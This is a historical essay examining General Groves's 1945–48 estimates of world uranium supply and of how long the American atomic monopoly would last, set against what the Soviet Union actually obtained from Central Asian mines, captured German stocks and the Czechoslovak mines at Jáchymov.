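| What Groves counted | Share of the Trust countries | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | Not named |
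| Large lower-grade deposits that could come into commercial production early | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden, 40% |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be worked in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35% (United States and India) | Russia and Argentina, 65% |

The 97% is a share of mine production at the time, not of the uranium in the ground or even in known deposits. A country with plenty of ore but no working mine would have counted as zero. American orders had also raised the figure by reopening the Canadian mine and creating most of the demand for Congo ore, so it partly reflects where the Manhattan Project had been buying.

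Groves forecast that the Trust's share would shrink over time. His figure for the distant future was still optimistic, because it counted India as a Trust country, and India became independent twenty months later.

Groves gave the 35% figure on the conditions of looking ahead ten years or more and ignoring cost. These conditions conflict, because a company might wait ten years before finding a deposit worth opening, but a government that ignores cost can send in labour and machinery at once. Groves touched on this when he mentioned Soviet production costs in the letter, but he did not ask how soon Soviet ore would become available if Stalin ignored them.

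The letter also omits several possible sources of Soviet uranium. Groves thought that prospectors might well find uranium in unexplored areas, and he gave China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as examples. He did not mention the unexplored parts of the Soviet Union, which were far larger, the Soviet zone of Germany, or Czechoslovakia, which had promised its ore to the Soviet Union the month before.

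Percentages were in any case a poor measure of the danger. A rival needed a certain tonnage, which Groves himself put at only 100 tons, and could reach it with a very small share of the world's supply. If the Manhattan Project's 10,000 short tons of oxide had been 97% of all the oxide produced, the missing 3% would have come to

10,000 × 3 ÷ 97 = about 310 short tons,

which contains some 260 short tons of uranium, more than a full load for the B Reactor. This is only an illustration. The project's total included old stocks, and no one country would have received the whole remainder. But the Trust could have had 97% of the world's output and still have left enough for a first bomb.

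Groves told Patterson that all the figures were rough approximations and were constantly changing. Later writers have been less careful. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History turns his figure into 97% of worldwide uranium ore, and the historian Michael Gordin writes that the Trust monopolized 97% of the world's known uranium (Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*), but Groves made neither claim. If a museum and a good historian can omit the qualification decades later, busy officials could probably have done the same in 1945. The belief in Soviet scarcity is older than the letter, so the letter cannot have started it.

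### "No uranium in Russia"

On 23 April 1945, eleven days after Truman became president, Groves briefed the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on the whole bomb programme. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he described uranium as "not a widespread element in recoverable amounts". He named the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado Plateau as the only known sources of even moderate size. He did not list Jáchymov or anywhere in the Soviet Union. Stimson could fairly have concluded that the Soviet Union had no uranium worth mentioning, although Groves had not written that.

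A month later a much blunter version was apparently circulating. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, wanted to warn the new president about an atomic arms race. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, Truman's adviser on atomic matters and soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard went in late May with the chemist Harold Urey, and both men left frustrated, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences* (1968) that when he told Byrnes Russia might soon become an atomic power, Byrnes replied that General Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia.

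Historians often quote this remark as evidence of what Groves believed, but it is third-hand. Szilard, who was no friend of Groves, was recalling what Byrnes had told him fifteen years earlier about what Groves had said. He recorded the story on tape in 1960, when he was ill, and it was published in 1968. Still, it is plausible. Either Groves or Byrnes could easily have dropped the adjectives from the April list of "known" and "substantial" sources, turning it into a statement that Russia had none. By December, at least, Groves was writing that a good part of the world's large low-grade deposits lay in Russia.

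By his own recollection, Szilard answered Byrnes by challenging the weakest part of the premise. He said that Russia had access to some rich ore in Czechoslovakia and that it was very unlikely that so vast a country had no low-grade ore. Miners had ignored such ore only because it was unprofitable at the price of radium, but a government making bombs did not need to make a profit. Szilard doubted that anyone in America could responsibly say that Russia had no low-grade ore. Groves had himself used a phrase about disregarding costs, and it should have led him to nearly the same argument.

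### How long Groves gave the Soviet Union

Groves made several inconsistent forecasts between 1945 and 1948. The first three in this table are from Gordin's account, and the last is from Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*.

| Date | Audience | Time needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Meeting in the Secretary of War's office | 3 years for the science and 5 for the industrial problems | A major effort, with help from German scientists |
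| | | 7–10 years | Normal peacetime effort |
| 9 October 1945 | House committee | 5–20 years | Depends on how all-out the effort is and how far the country neglects security |
| 29 November 1945 | Senate committee | 15–20 years, probably nearer 20 | Complete secrecy |
| June 1948 | Readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* | At least 10 years | Even with complete American blueprints from the day of Japan's surrender |

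The conditions Groves attached to his forecasts matter more than the numbers. If the September figures mean that the scientists would work for three years and the engineers for another five, he expected a Soviet bomb in 1953. If the two groups could work at the same time, he expected one in 1950, a year after the actual Soviet test. His range for the House committee also began at five years, so his fastest estimate was twice close to what happened. He then told the Senate fifteen to twenty years, assuming complete secrecy, which he thought would slow the work. Four days later he signed the letter naming Russia as a country that might challenge the Trust's position in the near future. The letter did not strictly contradict his Senate testimony, since a country could challenge the Trust's position without having a finished bomb, but Patterson and the senators would have formed quite different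 impressions.

His low opinion of Soviet industry came partly from American industrialists. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the Hanford reactors and, earlier, an ammonia plant in Moscow. Read remembered workers in Moscow so poorly trained that they let the machinery pound itself to pieces. He thought the Soviets could not build a plant like Hanford in their lifetimes, even with the American plans.

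On 1 June four more executives gave their views to the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on atomic policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming it had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with German help it might have a pilot plant for electromagnetic separation in nine months and a working one in three years or more. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet factories could make the equipment precisely enough. James Rafferty of Union Carbide gave the longest estimate, at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant, including five years to develop the porous barriers that separate the isotopes.

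In Houghton's account, Groves grew more confident of a long monopoly as he listened to these estimates. Yet they did not really support a figure of twenty years, or even ten. Rafferty's estimate of a decade was for one method of extracting uranium-235, and a country could make plutonium without that method. The date of a first bomb depends on the quickest route, and Carpenter's estimate for plutonium pointed to a plant in 1949 or 1950. In his 1948 article, Groves again emphasized the diffusion plant, with its 12,000 construction drawings, as evidence of how much the Soviets would have to copy. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviet Union would do everything as the United States had.

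Ore hardly appears in any of these forecasts. Its absence from the public ones proves little, because the Trust's holdings were among the most closely guarded secrets in Washington and Groves could not have cited them to a newspaper or an open hearing. The September meeting is better evidence because Groves was speaking privately, in the Secretary of War's office. He divided the job into scientific knowledge and industrial problems, and gave no separate time for finding and mining uranium. He may have counted mining among the industrial problems, but nothing in his figures suggests that they depended on ore.

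He did not need to add time for ore, because a country can prospect for uranium while it builds its factories, and the slower task sets the date. Someone who expected the factories to take ten years would reach the same estimate whether the ore took two years or nine. The scarcity premise mattered as a second reason to expect a long monopoly. An official who began to doubt that Soviet engineers were so backward could still believe they would have no uranium for their reactors. But both arguments depended on how much effort and money the Soviet government would commit, so both would weaken together if Stalin put everything he had into the bomb.

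Others treated ore as something a country either had or lacked. In March 1946 the State Department committee on international control considered how much harm disclosing American information would do. In its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the committee imagined a nation with the industry, the scientists and "the necessary raw materials" to arm itself within five years. The information might save such a nation up to a year. Because the five-year estimate assumed that the country already had uranium, it did not settle the argument about the Soviet Union.

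### The scientists who expected a short monopoly

James Franck's group of scientists in Chicago, which included Szilard, finished its memorandum on 11 June 1945, about two weeks after the Byrnes meeting. The passage on ore relied on the Czechoslovak mines and the size of the Soviet Union, two points that Szilard recalled making to Byrnes. He may have been repeating his argument there, but the memorandum was a joint work and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it.

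The Franck Report also contains the most accurate and exact of the early forecasts. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years after the first American demonstration to build a bomb, which points to 1948 or 1949. It also guessed that they would need eight to ten years to catch up with the United States if the Americans kept working hard. Giving two figures was an improvement on most later forecasts, because a country with one bomb poses a quite different danger from a country with as many bombs as its rival.

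The scientists based their guess mostly on physics. They argued that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American work within a few years, whatever the United States tried to conceal. The scientists were right about the date, but they had not accounted for the time needed to find and mine ore.

Szilard told a House committee in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might take six years to build a bomb. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz examined the question more systematically in their 1946 essay "How Close Is the Danger?". They considered Russia, France, China, Argentina (alone or with its neighbours), Sweden and Switzerland. For each country they asked what reason it had to build a bomb, how good its scientists and industry were, how far it had already got, and whether it could obtain uranium. Even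 taking ore into account, they predicted that the monopoly would last only about five years, until 1951. Both forecasts were about two years too late, a much smaller error than that in Groves's Senate testimony.

### Secret knowledge and long forecasts

Gordin argues that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly, while people with less tended to be more accurate. One reason he gives is that Groves knew how much of the world's uranium the Trust held, and most commentators did not. The forecasts below include the main ones in Gordin's essay and are compared with the monopoly's actual end in August 1949.

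| Forecaster | When | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's group | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Leslie Groves | June 1948 | 1955 at the earliest |
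| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | 1952 |

Groves and Compton fit the pattern, as does J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb for a long time, and admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess. In 1948 the CIA, which had its own secret information, thought mid-1953 was the probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

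But the pattern is weaker than it looks, especially the part about ore. Franck's group were insiders who worked in the laboratory that had developed the plutonium process, and one of them, Glenn Seaborg, had helped discover plutonium. They also knew in outline that Western countries held the largest known uranium deposits, yet they gave the shortest forecast in the table. They lacked Groves's detailed knowledge of the Trust's contracts, but it is hard to see why those details should add ten years to a forecast when general knowledge of the deposits had added none.

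Groves's own figures are a second difficulty for the theory that his secret knowledge of ore lengthened his forecasts. If it had, he should have given the longest ones in private, to people who knew the secret or could be told it. Instead, he forecast seven to ten years or less in the Secretary of War's office and fifteen to twenty before the Senate. The different conditions explain some of this gap, but they do not support the theory.

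Groves also had secret knowledge that should have shortened his estimate. In the April memorandum he told Stimson that the Russians had been trying since early 1943 to obtain information about the project, partly through spies. Gordin notes that Groves knew more about this espionage than anyone else making forecasts and seems to have left it out of his estimate. He used the secret information that agreed with what he already thought about Soviet industry.

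Gordin also gives a simpler explanation, that each forecaster judged the whole task by the part he knew best. The physicists knew that the physics was not very hard and that their Soviet colleagues were good at it. Groves had spent the war on factories, railways, labour and supplies, and expected a ruined country to fail at them. Gordin adds that Groves was largely right about what was difficult, since shortages of uranium and weak heavy industry slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. The physicists underrated these obstacles but still came closest to the date, because Stalin overcame them through sacrifices that Groves had not expected him to make. Compton, a physicist who thought that the bomb might not come before 1970, is an exception, and with so few forecasters one exception weakens the explanation considerably.

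The forecasters may not all have been predicting the same thing. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who sat on the Senate committee that had heard Groves, wrote on 10 December 1945 that Russia could work out the "atom science" in perhaps two years. That could mean the theory, a reactor or a bomb. Gordin points out that "five years" was especially slippery. People gave that same answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. The repeated number made the forecasters seem to agree, and each could take comfort from the others without noticing that their reasons differed.

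Secrecy probably harmed the ore estimates most by keeping them from people who could have corrected them. Szilard could tell Byrnes that the claim about Russia was implausible, but he could not see the survey, and Byrnes had no reason to prefer a physicist's guess about geology to the word of the general who had paid for the survey. Groves asked Patterson to keep the letter's contents even from Americans, who might be tempted to profit from them. The government did not release the Union Mines maps and reports for the Colorado Plateau until the late 1950s and early 1960s, after the American uranium boom had peaked.

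## The uranium the Soviet Union had in 1945

None of the uranium sources that Groves listed for Stimson in April 1945 was in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists did have very little uranium to put into a reactor at the time. According to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), the Moscow laboratory of Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet bomb project, had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. That contained about six tons of uranium, or 3% of what the B Reactor held. By the autumn Kurchatov had about forty times as much, nearly all of it from Germany.

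### Radium mines in Central Asia

Russian uranium mining began at Tiuia-Muiun, on the edge of the Fergana Valley in what is now Kyrgyzstan. V. A. Spechev, a copper prospector, took a sample there in 1899 but lost interest when it turned out to hold little copper. Scientists in St Petersburg later found uranium in the sample. In 1908 a private company opened a mine at the site to obtain radium, and sent the ore abroad for processing.

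The Bolsheviks suppressed private mining after 1917, so scientists had to take over the prospecting. Mellor describes three of them. Vladimir Vernadsky, a geochemist, had been urging the government to study Russia's radioactive minerals since before the First World War. His pupil Alexander Fersman ran the radium division of a state commission on natural resources, and another pupil, the radiochemist Vitaly Khlopin, isolated radium in 1921 from ore left behind in Petrograd. The government founded a State Radium Institute in January 1922, with Vernadsky as director and Khlopin as his deputy. The scientists could not get much money until they showed that radioactive minerals were useful, which required more minerals to work on.

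Tiuia-Muiun reopened in 1923. Its ore ranged from 0.14% to 4.52% uranium oxide, and by 1936 miners had dug about 5,000 tons, containing 17 to 20 grams of radium. At the usual ratio of three million to one, the uranium in it came to

17 to 20 g × 3,000,000 = 51 to 60 tons,

an average of a little over 1%. By Soviet standards this was rich ore, but thirteen years of mining had produced less than a third of a load for the B Reactor. In 1936 the miners struck groundwater and the mine closed. It stayed almost idle through the 1940s, although the atomic project revived the government's interest in it, as Zakirova (2026), in *The history of the Tyuya-Muyun radium deposit development*, recounts.

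The other important deposit was at Taboshar, in northern Tajikistan. In 1925 state geologists testing old rock samples from a museum found one that was highly radioactive, and two years later they traced it there. Taboshar remained the richest known uranium source in the country for decades, but its ore was poor and the mine shut in 1929. Mining resumed there on a small scale in the mid-1930s. By then the cheapest Soviet radium came from salt water in the Ukhta oil field, in the far north of European Russia, so the country could meet its need for radium without mining uranium ore.

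Geologists kept finding smaller deposits, including Adrasman in 1934 and Uigursai in 1938, both in Central Asia, and published their findings. After the war, D. B. Shimkin of Harvard went through the Soviet geological literature and found reports of uranium from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia, according to Time. Anyone who read Russian and had access to a good library could therefore have refuted the remark that there was no uranium in Russia. But a reader could not have learned from the literature how many of these deposits were worth mining.

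### The Uranium Commission and the wartime search

The discovery of fission gave Vernadsky the practical argument he had lacked. In 1940 he, Fersman and Khlopin wrote to the Academy of Sciences and senior officials. They warned that Germany and the United States might dominate nuclear technology, and they asked for a stock of uranium. The Academy set up a Commission on the Uranium Problem. Vernadsky, who was 77, declined to lead it, and Khlopin took the post.

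At the end of 1940 the commission had 1.5 tons of uranium, less than half of what the tiny Canadian reactor ZEEP later needed. It planned to prospect only in Central Asia, where geologists already knew there was uranium but also that most of it was low-grade and scattered. Mellor thinks the scientists chose the region because they could not risk a failure. Extracting uranium from such ore cost about ten times as much as extracting other metals, and ministries had little reason to pay. In 1941 officials downgraded the status of the Taboshar mine, which Vernadsky called "unintentional sabotage". He complained in his diary that uranium was still a niche concern. Four days later Germany invaded, and the commission's work stopped.

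On 27 November 1942, after intelligence about the British and American projects had reached Moscow, the State Defence Committee, the small wartime body through which Stalin ran the country, ordered uranium mining to resume, starting at Taboshar. Geologists searched on a large scale in 1943 and 1944 but found no new deposits. In December 1944 the committee transferred the uranium mines to the secret police, the NKVD, whose chief, Lavrenty Beria, had argued that the existing managers were failing. Beria's deputy for uranium, Avraamy Zavenyagin, had run the nickel mines at Norilsk, in the Arctic, with convict labour.

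According to Mellor, the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore in spring 1945. This figure could mean at least two things. If it was the weight of the rock, the ore contained only 0.3 ton of uranium at a grade of 0.07%, the average in Central Asia the next year. If it was the weight of the uranium in ore that the NKVD judged worth mining, it was enough to load the B Reactor more than twice, though all of it was still underground.

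The second reading is more likely. Zakirova cites an NKVD note of 16 April 1945 on the reserves of "industrial uranium ores" in the Central Asian deposits, which fits the date and would make the 430 tons a count of reserves. This reading also fits the estimate in Ichikawa (2021), *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, of about 1,400 tons, probably measured as metal, for January 1947, after two more years of prospecting. On this reading, the NKVD had located enough uranium for a production reactor by the end of the war in Europe, but hardly any of it had been mined.

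### Buying uranium in New York

The Soviet Union also tried to buy uranium from the United States. On 1 February 1943 its purchasing commission in Washington asked Chemator, a New York chemicals broker, for 220 pounds of uranium oxide, 220 pounds of uranium nitrate and 25 pounds of uranium metal. The commission said the compounds were for military medicine and the metal was for hardening gun barrels. In March a Denver company sent 200 pounds of the oxide and all the nitrate to a Soviet officer at an airfield in Great Falls, Montana, from which Lend-Lease aircraft flew to Russia. A second order, for 500 pounds of each compound, came from the refinery at Port Hope in Canada. The two lots together cost $4,400. These details come from the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950), held after newspapers and radio had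 covered the story.

The compounds weighed 1,420 pounds (644 kilograms) and contained roughly 425 kilograms of uranium, about 0.2% of the uranium needed to load the B Reactor. Oleynikov repeats a lower total of 300 kilograms of compounds, plus 10 kilograms of metal. The committee's figure for the compounds is better, because it rests on export licences and the broker's account of each order, although its investigators never found the aircraft manifests. The metal is less certain. The government licensed an export of 25 pounds in April 1943, but Chemator never managed to supply any.

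Groves's part in this is also disputed. In an account that Oleynikov quotes, he stepped in to let the first order through because a refusal would have hinted at the American project and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. In a letter of November 1946, Groves wrote that his office had tried to stop the shipment but gave up when it found that everything had already been arranged. By 1946 he had good reason to want to look vigilant, but the letter is the earlier and more direct evidence. His office also cut off American supplies soon after the shipment, so the second order had to come from Canada.

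In March 1943 the purchasing commission asked for several tons of uranium compounds, and in August it asked whether the Americans could find another 10 to 15 tons, both times without success. The House committee's investigator suggested that the Soviets may have been testing whether Washington treated uranium as a strategic material. That may well be true, but they also needed the uranium. Fifteen tons would have been twice what Kurchatov's laboratory had two years later.

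### The contest for Germany's uranium

Germany had far more uranium than the Soviet Union, because in 1940 it had seized Union Minière's stocks in Belgium. American and British officials knew that much of this material was in places the Red Army would soon occupy. In April 1945 a joint party found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore and compounds at Stassfurt, in the future Soviet zone, and trucked it west. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes a wider effort to collect German scientists and materials, sometimes from areas promised to the French or the Soviets.

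The Auer company's works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, had made the uranium metal for the German project. Oranienburg was also going to be in the Soviet zone. The Western allies could not carry the works off, so American bombers wrecked them in March 1945.

The Soviet search started late. On 23 March Beria proposed in Stalin's office that special teams look for German atomic technology and the people who created it. About forty Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, when Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff. In Vienna an advance party picked up nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. The main group landed in Berlin on 3 May, the physicists dressed as NKVD colonels.

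The Soviet team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg, along with technical specifications and descriptions of the process. Much of the oxide had survived the bombing that destroyed the factory. The team also detained Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, who knew how to turn the oxide into uranium metal for reactors. Soldiers dismantled what remained of the plant, and on 9 June the Soviets flew Riehl to Moscow with his family and some of his staff.

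Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, had meanwhile set out on their own search. At a former paint factory in Berlin, a bookkeeper showed them a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had gone. In Potsdam they learned the name of the man who had run the company's Belgian office, and they had Soviet military counterintelligence arrest him. He would not tell the physicists where the uranium was, but after a night with the counterintelligence officers he said it was in Neustadt.

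Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt-Glewe. Germany has about twenty towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the two men had already visited the other nine without success. In Neustadt-Glewe they searched the warehouse of a leather tannery and at first saw only barrels of lead. The tannery's chief engineer then mentioned that another firm had stored some goods in the barrels next to the lead, and these proved to be the uranium oxide.

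In 1946 Kurchatov put the total found at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov thinks this agrees with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe, but those add up to only a little over 200 tons. The rest may have come from smaller lots, or the estimates for the two sites may be low. If all 300 tons were oxide, they contained about 255 tons of uranium. Even 200 tons of oxide would have contained about 170 tons, nearly thirty times what Kurchatov had in May 1945.

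The table sets out what each of the main figures counts.

| Date | Amount | What it counts | Uranium in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–36 | 5,000 tons | Ore dug at Tiuia-Muiun | 51–60 tons |
| End of 1940 | 1.5 tons | Uranium the scientists had in hand | 1.5 tons |
| 1943 | 0.64 ton | Compounds bought in the United States and Canada | About 0.4 ton |
| Spring 1945 | 430 tons | "Available ore", probably reserves still in the ground | Probably 430 tons; 0.3 ton if it means raw ore at 0.07% |
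| May 1945 | 7 tons | Oxide available to Kurchatov's laboratory | About 6 tons |
| Summer 1945 | 300 tons | Oxide and other compounds taken from Germany | Up to about 255 tons |

The Americans and British took the larger share of the German stock, but it mattered less to them because the Manhattan Project was already buying uranium oxide by the thousand tons. The Soviet Union had almost no uranium, and its smaller share was about what it needed for one production reactor. At least some of that share came from the Congo. According to Ichikawa, Kikoin and his colleagues found 100 tons of crude oxide made from ore that had reached Germany through occupied Belgium. Germany controlled that ore before the Trust was created, so the Trust could not have bought it.

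### Combine No. 6

The German stock was a one-time gain, and the Soviet government still needed mines. It was already negotiating for the uranium of Jáchymov and would soon be mining in Saxony. At home it relied mainly on Combine No. 6, which the State Defence Committee set up in May 1945 to run the Central Asian mines. The combine had its headquarters first in Fergana and later in Leninabad, now Khujand, in Tajikistan. In October the combine passed from the NKVD to the First Chief Directorate, the new agency responsible for building the bomb.

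According to the Nuclear Museum, the uranium deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were promising but so isolated that adequate roads and buildings would take years to build. At first miners dug almost entirely by hand, shovelled the ore into small wagons and loaded it onto donkeys and camels. Many of the miners were convicts hoping for an amnesty. The NKVD supplied convicts and deported people to build new mines, and it put camp prisoners to work in mines and mills that had once employed ordinary workers. A pilot plant near Leninabad began to extract uranium from the ore in 1945, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium in Tajikistan*.

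In 1946 the combine mined 18,000 tons of ore and recovered seven tons of uranium metal from it. These figures fit the others that Ichikawa gives. The ore averaged 0.07% uranium and Soviet mills recovered about 56% of what was in it, so

18,000 × 0.0007 × 0.56 = about 7 tons.

Producing one ton of uranium took nearly 2,600 tons of rock. At that rate, the combine would have needed more than 28 years to produce enough uranium to fill the B Reactor once.

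Newer mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus added to this, but their figures are harder to believe. They reportedly produced 13.4 tons of uranium from 13,500 tons of ore in 1946. That would require ore containing 0.1% uranium and no losses, but ore from the two main Ukrainian mines averaged 0.05%. In another count, the whole Soviet supply for the year was 100.8 tons, 62 of them from abroad. That leaves 39 tons for the domestic mines, nearly twice the sum of the two regional figures. At the 1946 rate, Soviet mines alone would have taken five to ten years to fill one Hanford-type reactor, depending on the count.

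The government responded by sending more people and money. It spent 196 million roubles on the combine in 1946 and 249 million in 1947. By April 1947 the combine employed 9,897 people, nearly a quarter of the directorate's staff, and at the end of 1948 it employed about twice as many as the centre in the Urals that was to make the plutonium. Its workforce reached 21,120 by October 1949 and 32,039 in 1951, spread over 11 mines and 8 chemical plants. The ore's grade did not improve, and averaged 0.06% in 1951.

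Output in 1950 is harder to establish. Ichikawa gives 2,080.7 tons of uranium ore, up from 471 tons in 1945. Neither figure can be raw ore from all the Soviet mines, because the combine alone dug 18,000 tons in 1946. The 471 tons cannot be uranium produced in 1945 either, because the total supply a year later was barely 100 tons. That figure is close to the NKVD's 430 tons and may also be an estimate of reserves.

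The figure for 1950 is more plausible as uranium, but too high for Soviet mines alone. Producing that much from ore containing 0.06% uranium would have taken some 3.5 million tons of ore in one year, even if the mills lost nothing. CIA analysts studying photographs of a large modern mill at Mayli-Say, fed by 13 mines, estimated that it had processed less than 2.4 million tons between 1950 and 1957. The total for 1950 therefore probably includes uranium from eastern Europe. In the years up to 1950, imports were sometimes three to four times domestic output. If that ratio held in 1950, Soviet mines produced roughly 420 to 520 tons, at least ten times as much as in 1946.

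The growth in output casts doubt on the claim that poor ore could not practicably replace rich ore. Soviet mines were producing useful amounts of uranium from rock that contained less than a tenth of one per cent of it. But this took an enormous workforce and about five years, so poor ore could not replace the barrels at Neustadt-Glewe in 1945 and 1946, when Kurchatov was trying to assemble his first reactor fuel.

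### Central Asia or the Urals

American intelligence knew little about any of this, and one of its own historians later put the mines in the wrong place. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) states that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium deposits in the Ural Mountains, but it names no deposit and relies on a single secondary source.

Soviet geologists disagree in *USSR Uranium Raw Material Base* (Laverov, Velichkin and colleagues, 1993), a translation of a report that a Soviet delegation gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1991. The report lists the uranium regions in the order of their discovery. Three were discovered before 1950: the Karamazar district around the Fergana Valley, Krivoy Rog in Ukraine and Stavropol in the North Caucasus. It lists deposits in the Transural region only among the discoveries of the 1970s and 1980s. Ichikawa, who works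 from Russian documents and memoirs, also places the mines of 1946 in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus.

Even the CIA's early information pointed to Central Asia. A German scientist who returned from a job interview in the Soviet Union reported that a former director of the Jáchymov mines was working near Tashkent, and Steury himself mentions that this man was prospecting for uranium there. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet test was in the Urals, near the town of Kyshtym, so someone may have confused where the Soviets used the uranium with where they mined it.

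Even with this correction, Steury is right on his larger point that the Soviet Union had usable ore of its own that Western analysts missed. But he understates how poor the ore was. He says the Soviets had to make do with ore that often held as little as 1–2% uranium, but the Central Asian ore of 1946 held at most a fourteenth as much.

The Soviet Union did, however, have a great deal of uranium in the ground. In January 1947, after the government had sent out 245 prospecting parties, the estimate was 1,400 tons. The Karamazar district eventually proved to hold 20,000 tons, the Stavropol region about 5,000 and the Krivoy Rog region 35,900. Many of the largest later finds, in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, came only in the 1950s, when geologists could measure radiation from aircraft. The rich and secure domestic deposit that Vernadsky had wanted was found east of Lake Baikal in 1963.

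## The Czechoslovak mines at Jáchymov

The Soviet Union controlled the mines at Jáchymov, which were much richer than its domestic deposits, where miners were digging ore that held less than a tenth of one per cent uranium. The Trust never had a chance to buy the Jáchymov ore, because Germany seized the district in 1938, six years before the Trust existed, and the Red Army took over when Germany collapsed. According to Hakl's (2021) study of the Czechoslovak uranium industry, *Vznik a vývoj uranového průmyslu v Československu v letech 1945-1960*, about sixty Soviet soldiers guarded the mines and admitted only people with a Soviet pass.

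In late August 1945, three weeks after Hiroshima, a Soviet general inspected the mines with Colonel Semyon Alexandrov, a geologist who worked for Beria's security service. They requested ore samples and figures on the reserves, and asked whether other foreigners had shown interest in the mines. Czechoslovak officers asked Prague what to do about such visits, and the prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, told them to do nothing.

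Jáchymov was famous, but it had yielded only 469.5 tons of uranium between 1853 and 1945, according to René's *History of Uranium Mining in Central Europe* (2018). That was enough to fill the B Reactor a little more than twice. Soviet experts thought that only about 1,000 tons remained, according to Tomek's *Československý uran 1945*. Tomek calls this a figure for ore, but he uses the same word for quantities that his tables count as uranium metal, so the experts probably meant metal too. Jáchymov then produced 7,189 tons between 1945 and 1964, about seven times the estimate, even though the geologists who made it had free access to the mine and its records.

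### Bargaining over the mine

Fierlinger began secret talks in August with Ivan Bakulin, a Soviet trade official. In the first Czechoslovak draft, of 19 September, a state company under purely Czechoslovak control would sell the Soviet Union an amount of ore that the two sides would set each year. A week later, Bakulin asked instead for a joint company, half Soviet, with the right to prospect anywhere in Czechoslovakia. All its uranium would go to the Soviet Union, which would send back half the radium.

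Fierlinger and the other ministers at that meeting must have understood what the uranium was for, because Alexandrov told them that the Americans meant to be the only ones making atomic bombs and that the Soviet Union wanted to make them too.

The Czechoslovaks refused the joint company. They were about to nationalise much of their industry, including foreign holdings, and other foreign investors could have cited a half-Soviet mine as a precedent. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, insisted on it. In late October Fierlinger replied that if Moscow kept demanding a joint company, he would have to tell the whole cabinet about the talks, and the debate might delay the treaty or wreck it. Molotov gave way within two weeks.

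President Edvard Beneš objected mainly to letting the Soviet Union have all the ore. Fierlinger told him that Moscow might support Czechoslovakia's claims to land on the Polish border in return, but it never did. Bakulin wanted a term of thirty years, and Beneš got it down to twenty. They also agreed that a joint commission would decide how much ore stayed in Czechoslovakia, up to 10% in the first five years.

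The prime minister and his deputies discussed the draft on 17 November. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, found the discussion superficial. Fierlinger said that the Soviets were looking especially at economic uses of atomic energy, although he had heard Alexandrov say otherwise. Jan Šrámek, the priest who led the Catholic party, asked for an adequate price, but nobody could say what that was because there was no open market in uranium. He seems to have confused uranium with radium. He also feared that Soviet technical help might go too far, while the Communist minister of agriculture expected it to be very generous. Jaroslav Stránský thought the business could be profitable if Czechoslovakia kept control of the company.

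The full cabinet first saw the treaty on 23 November and approved it the same day. Hubert Ripka, the minister of foreign trade, signed it with Bakulin at half past seven that evening. Fierlinger had assured his colleagues that parliament need not vote on it because it would cost the state nothing. According to Hakl, the protocol that Ripka signed had four clauses, while the one the cabinet had approved had two. One of the new clauses made the whole agreement strictly confidential.

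### The treaty and the Belgian agreement

The treaty refers to "radium and other radioactive elements" and never mentions uranium. Zeman thinks the Soviets may have modelled it on the Belgian agreement of September 1944, which their spies could have told them about.

| | Belgian agreement, 1944 | Czechoslovak treaty, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the mine | A private company, Union Minière | A new state company, with a Soviet technical director, chief engineer and head of technical control |
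| What the buyer got | 1,720 short tons of oxide, then first refusal for ten years | All ore not left in the country by the joint commission, for twenty years |
| Price | Left to a commercial contract | Cost of production plus a "normal" profit |
| Ore kept at home | Reasonable amounts for research and for industry other than energy | Up to 10% in the first five years |
| What the seller got besides money | Help with equipment and a promised share in commercial atomic energy | Technical help and half of any radium extracted |
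| Secrecy | Military secret | Strictly confidential |

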